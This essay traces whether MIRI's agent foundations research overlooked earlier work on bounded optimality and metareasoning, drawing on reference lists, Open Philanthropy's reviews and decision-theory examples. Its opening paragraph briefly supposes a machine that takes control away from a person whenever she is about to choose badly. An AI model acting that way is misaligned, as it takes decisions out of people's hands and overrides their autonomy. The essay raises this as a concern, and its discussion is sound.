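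Even a program that correctly separated a person's goals from her mistakes might still leave her with less control over her own decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that a machine that serves a person's goals perfectly would have a reason to take control away from her whenever she was about to choose badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warned that machines could reduce people's autonomy by helping them with flawed plans, and wanted such help to depend on consent. A person may want to decide for herself, even if she makes mistakes, and a program will miss this if it treats each mistake only as a failure to reach some other goal.

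## Whether the earlier work was overlooked

Russell worked on both inverse reinforcement learning and bounded optimality. In MIRI's founding agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called inverse reinforcement learning "a good start" on teaching machines what people want, but they did not cite the work on bounded optimality. In a supporting paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), they asked what makes a decision the best one available and cited Russell only as the co-author of a textbook.

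### What the reference lists contain

The table shows what each of these two papers and three later ones takes from the work on reasoning with limited computing power by Simon, Good, Horvitz, Russell and Wefald, and Russell and Subramanian.

| Publication | Use of the earlier work |
|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, agenda (2014) | None. The references include Good on the intelligence explosion, and Russell on logic and on learning preferences. |
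| Soares and Fallenstein, decision theory (2015) | None. The references include Russell's textbook. |
| Demski and Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* (2019) | None. Russell appears as a co-author of a paper on learning human preferences. |
| Critch and Krueger, ARCHES (2020) | Discusses Russell and Wefald, and Good's dynamic probabilities. |
| Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, BRIAs (2023) | Compares BRIAs with bounded optimality. |

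A newcomer who read only the first three would not learn that the earlier theories exist. Some of the same people later corrected this omission. Demski, for example, co-wrote both *Embedded Agency* and the paper on BRIAs.

Soares and Fallenstein did draw on some older research. They based their argument on Shannon's 1950 paper on chess and traced the study of logical uncertainty to logicians of the 1950s and 1960s. The AI researchers of the 1980s instead came to limited computing through work on game programs and medical advice. Someone who followed the references in one literature might never have found the other.

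A reference to Horvitz would have improved the passage of the agenda where Soares and Fallenstein wrote that game theory, standard probability theory and Bayesian networks all assume logical omniscience. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman used a Bayesian network for the ventilator decision in 1989. They had no general theory of what to believe about an unfinished calculation, so the agenda's criticism is still valid. But without the reference, readers could easily conclude that nobody had tried to use these tools under a limit on computing.

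Reference lists are poor evidence of what people knew. Soares and Fallenstein cited the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, which explains bounded optimality in its last chapter. Demski and Garrabrant cited Orseau and Ring, who discuss and build on Russell's work on limited agents.

The earlier work had also come up on LessWrong, in a discussion of possible uses for a theory of logical uncertainty. One reader pointed out that every search problem in AI is a case of logical uncertainty. The person who had started the discussion thought the idea was promising, looked it up, and found that researchers were already using probability to guide such searches. The reader then gave a list that included Good's paper on computer chess, two by Russell and Wefald, and the one by Hay and colleagues. Some people on the forum therefore knew this literature well, while others were working on the same subject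 without drawing on it.

The lists also cannot show whether the omission did any harm. Work on bounded optimality would not have helped anyone set odds for the bet on pi, though work on metareasoning might have helped them choose what to think about.

### A policy of choosing uncrowded topics

The agenda's stated policy explains part of the gap. Soares and Fallenstein limited themselves to topics that were tractable, uncrowded, focused, and unsafe to leave to AI systems. By "uncrowded" they meant that few people were working on a topic and that ordinary AI research might not solve it. By "focused" they meant that studying a topic would help people design aligned systems in particular, not just capable ones. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, mainly because an active community was already studying it.

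Metareasoning would probably have failed the test of focus, since a program that chooses its computations well becomes more capable whatever its goal is. However, Soares and Fallenstein kept decision theory and logical uncertainty, even though they acknowledged that some people thought the same of those topics. They replied that progress on them would help with capable systems but would make aligned ones "markedly easier" to design.

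The policy is a good reason not to work on a crowded topic, but a weaker reason not to mention it. Soares and Fallenstein named program verification and explained why they had left it out, but they did not do this for the existing work on limited rationality.

### Russell and Horvitz in AI safety

Horvitz and Russell themselves became prominent in AI safety. In 2008 and 2009, as president of the main American AI association, Horvitz convened a panel on the long-term future of AI, which considered the possible loss of human control. In 2014 he set up a study at Stanford that is meant to follow the effects of AI for a hundred years. Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and in 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book on how to keep advanced AI under control. A MIRI staff member later recalled, though not with certainty, that Russell was among those who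 preferred the name "agent foundations" for MIRI's research.

MIRI's researchers had therefore very probably heard of these people. The references suggest that they knew Good for his warning about self-improving machines and Russell for his work on preferences. Russell's own safety research may have encouraged this, because its main theme is that machines should be uncertain about what people want, and it deals much less with limited computing.

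### The reviewers' complaints

Published accusations that agent foundations overlooked or reinvented bounded optimality are hard to find. The closest thing to one is in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was deciding how much money to give MIRI. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and had four Open Philanthropy technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student assess them.

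One of the papers, *Inductive Coherence*, was a forerunner of logical induction. It describes a program that takes a sentence and a number *n* and returns a probability, which converges as *n* grows. An outside reviewer who was working on how to make the best decisions under computational limits saw some overlap with that research, which "goes back to Russell and Horvitz in computer science", but described the thrust of MIRI's paper as quite different and less interesting.

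The complaint was about the choice of problem, not about credit for earlier work. The program's running time grows doubly exponentially with *n*, so someone who has to decide soon can only use a small *n*. The reviewer strongly suspected that no general way exists to tell how close the answer for a small *n* is to the final one. The only earlier work the reviewer wanted MIRI to compare with its own was E. Mark Gold's 1960s research on learners that eventually settle on the right grammar for a language.

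A second paper drew more direct criticism for overlooking earlier work. It concerns a program that predicts the results of computations when the correct answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One reviewer listed nine works on learning with delayed feedback and said that MIRI had missed some of them and misdescribed at least one. The reviewer thought MIRI could have used the existing framework and should have explained why a simple standard algorithm would not work. The reviewer also found it almost self-defeating to allow unlimited computing power in a paper on a question that arises only because computing power is limited.

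Another outside reviewer of the same paper disagreed about its originality, calling the set-up "pretty novel" and accepting that it did not draw on earlier work. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers found the proof complicated and could not tell whether the problem required that complexity or MIRI did not know the literature well enough. The outside reviewer of a third paper, about programs that reason about their own proofs, was satisfied that MIRI had built on the most relevant work.

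In these reviews, experts sometimes found MIRI's reading too narrow, but the sample is small. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have achieved substantially more. A supervisor who knows the field can tell a student what others have already done, so the comparison fits the complaints about missing references. Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000.

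In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) defended working outside the established fields. He expected MIRI to have more effect by studying questions that do not suit those fields' usual methods, and he described its most interesting results as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". The reviewer who mentioned Russell and Horvitz had also complained that MIRI's researchers lacked a computer scientist's sensibilities. Soares answered that complaint but not the remark about Russell and Horvitz.

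His defence describes a reasonable way to choose questions. Two of the papers under review, neither of which he found compelling alone, led within months to logical induction, a much stronger result. But an unusual question can still be closely related to earlier work. King's argument about the Bellman equation, for example, could have started from Russell and Subramanian's paper, which already contained the argument's central idea.

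### Working down from an ideal

The missing references reflect a disagreement about method. Russell and Subramanian thought that AI had chosen the wrong foundation, because perfect rationality "imposes fundamentally unsatisfiable requirements". MIRI chose to start from something very close to that foundation. Soares explained that its researchers begin with ideals such as Solomonoff induction, the uncomputable method of prediction on which AIXI is based, and work towards computable methods. On this approach, an algorithm with a doubly exponential running time counts as progress, because a computer could run it in principle.

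Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting by assuming unlimited computing power, because someone who cannot say what the best decision would be even under that assumption is probably not ready to design shortcuts for finding it. They also showed that the standard definitions of the best decision fail for reasons unrelated to computing power.

One of their examples is an AI system that trades shares and assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the system perfectly finds out whether there will be a scandal. The researcher demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the system would pay, or if there is a scandal and the system would refuse. The researcher explains all this in the demand but does not reveal which case applies.

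Suppose the system follows evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what the world is probably like if the agent takes it. Once it has received the demand, paying would mean a loss of $100 million and no scandal, while refusing would mean a scandal and a loss of $150 million. The system therefore pays, although paying cannot prevent a scandal.

| Policy | Loss without a scandal (99.6%) | Loss with a scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
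|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $100 million | $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $150 million | $0.6 million |

This system has applied its theory correctly, so a faster computer would not help it. The ideal itself leads to bad decisions, unlike in chess under tournament rules, where the ideal is sound but the player cannot reach it. Soares concluded from cases like this that a shortcut probably won't work well if it approximates something that would not work.

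Richard Ngo, another safety theorist, used nearly the same premise to reach the opposite conclusion. In an exchange on LessWrong, he doubted that research would get far by approximating perfect rationality if perfect rationality is an incoherent idea. He suggested that if AIXI is not worth studying, the version of AIXI with limits on time and program length probably isn't either, though he admitted knowing very little about that version.

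Demski partly agreed. He had come to doubt that perfect rationality is a meaningful limit, and he allowed that agent foundations may have put too much emphasis on it. But he objected to Ngo's treating logical induction as a study of that limit, since its main contribution was to make rationality more bounded. As he described the approach, safety theorists inherited idealised rationality from Bayesian decision theory and try to "drag it down to Earth". (He added that this description felt a bit fake.)

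He also thought the starting point deserved some trust, because people do fairly well at many gambles by choosing something to count as utility, estimating probabilities and taking averages. He distinguished two ways of moving from an ideal theory to a computable one. The limited version of AIXI forces an uncomputable theory into a computable form, whereas the work on logical induction had to solve new problems to get a computable result.

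This distinction is the best answer to Ngo. Work that began with an idealised theory led to a new standard for beliefs that does not require logical omniscience. Meeting that standard still takes an enormous amount of computation, so Demski's example shows that the method can produce a good theory of limited belief, but not a usable one.

### Whether unlimited reasoning is an ideal

The philosopher Gregory Wheeler has argued that unbounded rationality is not an ideal. A game that Soares and Fallenstein took from Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor, gives some reason to doubt the usual view that a limited agent does worse than an unlimited one and should come as close to it as possible.

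A person and an AI system each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The system can predict the person perfectly. The person knows this and writes 9, expecting the system to foresee it and choose the best reply, which is 1. The system does so. If the system could not predict her, she would not have had this reason to risk writing 9, and the two might well have settled on 5 each.

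The better predictor earns less because it predicts better. Soares and Fallenstein found this uncomfortable, but they treated it as a fault in one version of updateless decision theory. If an equally powerful system were known to write 5 regardless of what it predicted, the person would have no reason to write 9. The game is therefore evidence that more computing power can hurt an agent that uses it in a certain way, but it doesn't show that there is no ideal way to use it.

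Soares and Fallenstein did consider that they might never find a satisfactory ideal. They suggested that developers might then have an AI system work out which decision theory people would have chosen with more time to think. But developers would need to trust the system to choose well, and it would have to choose using whatever decision theory it already had.

Russell and Subramanian also relied on idealisation. They removed the impossible demand from the agent, but their designer still has to compare more programs than any real designer could.

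### Models that nobody would run

Demski and Garrabrant defended their idealised models by saying the models were not meant as designs. They did not expect anyone to write future AI systems in formal logic. They worried that people who build powerful systems would be working with the wrong basic concepts, and they doubted that researchers would correct these concepts through ordinary work on making AI more capable.

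They compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering. An engineer works backward from what a system has to do, while they started with whatever confused them and worked forward. They expected this approach to help them notice mistaken assumptions. It may also help explain which work they cited, because people who start from their own confusion have less reason to survey what others have built.

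The defence makes the work hard to judge, since a failure to produce anything useful does not count against it for a long time. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers preferred to start from real systems, and gave the example of research on Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns the value of its actions from experience. Q-learning tends to overestimate those values. Researchers identified this bias and corrected it with a variant called double Q-learning, which also performed better in modern systems. The adviser expected good research on faulty reasoning to look like this, and doubted that theorems about what happens in the limit would reveal much about a system that thinks for a while and then acts.

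Double Q-learning is a good example of what this approach can do, but it corrected a fault that people could observe in existing programs. The agenda concerned faults that might first appear in a system too capable for anyone to correct safely. How much its theory can help with those faults depends on the kind of system. Open Philanthropy's advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are built with deep learning.
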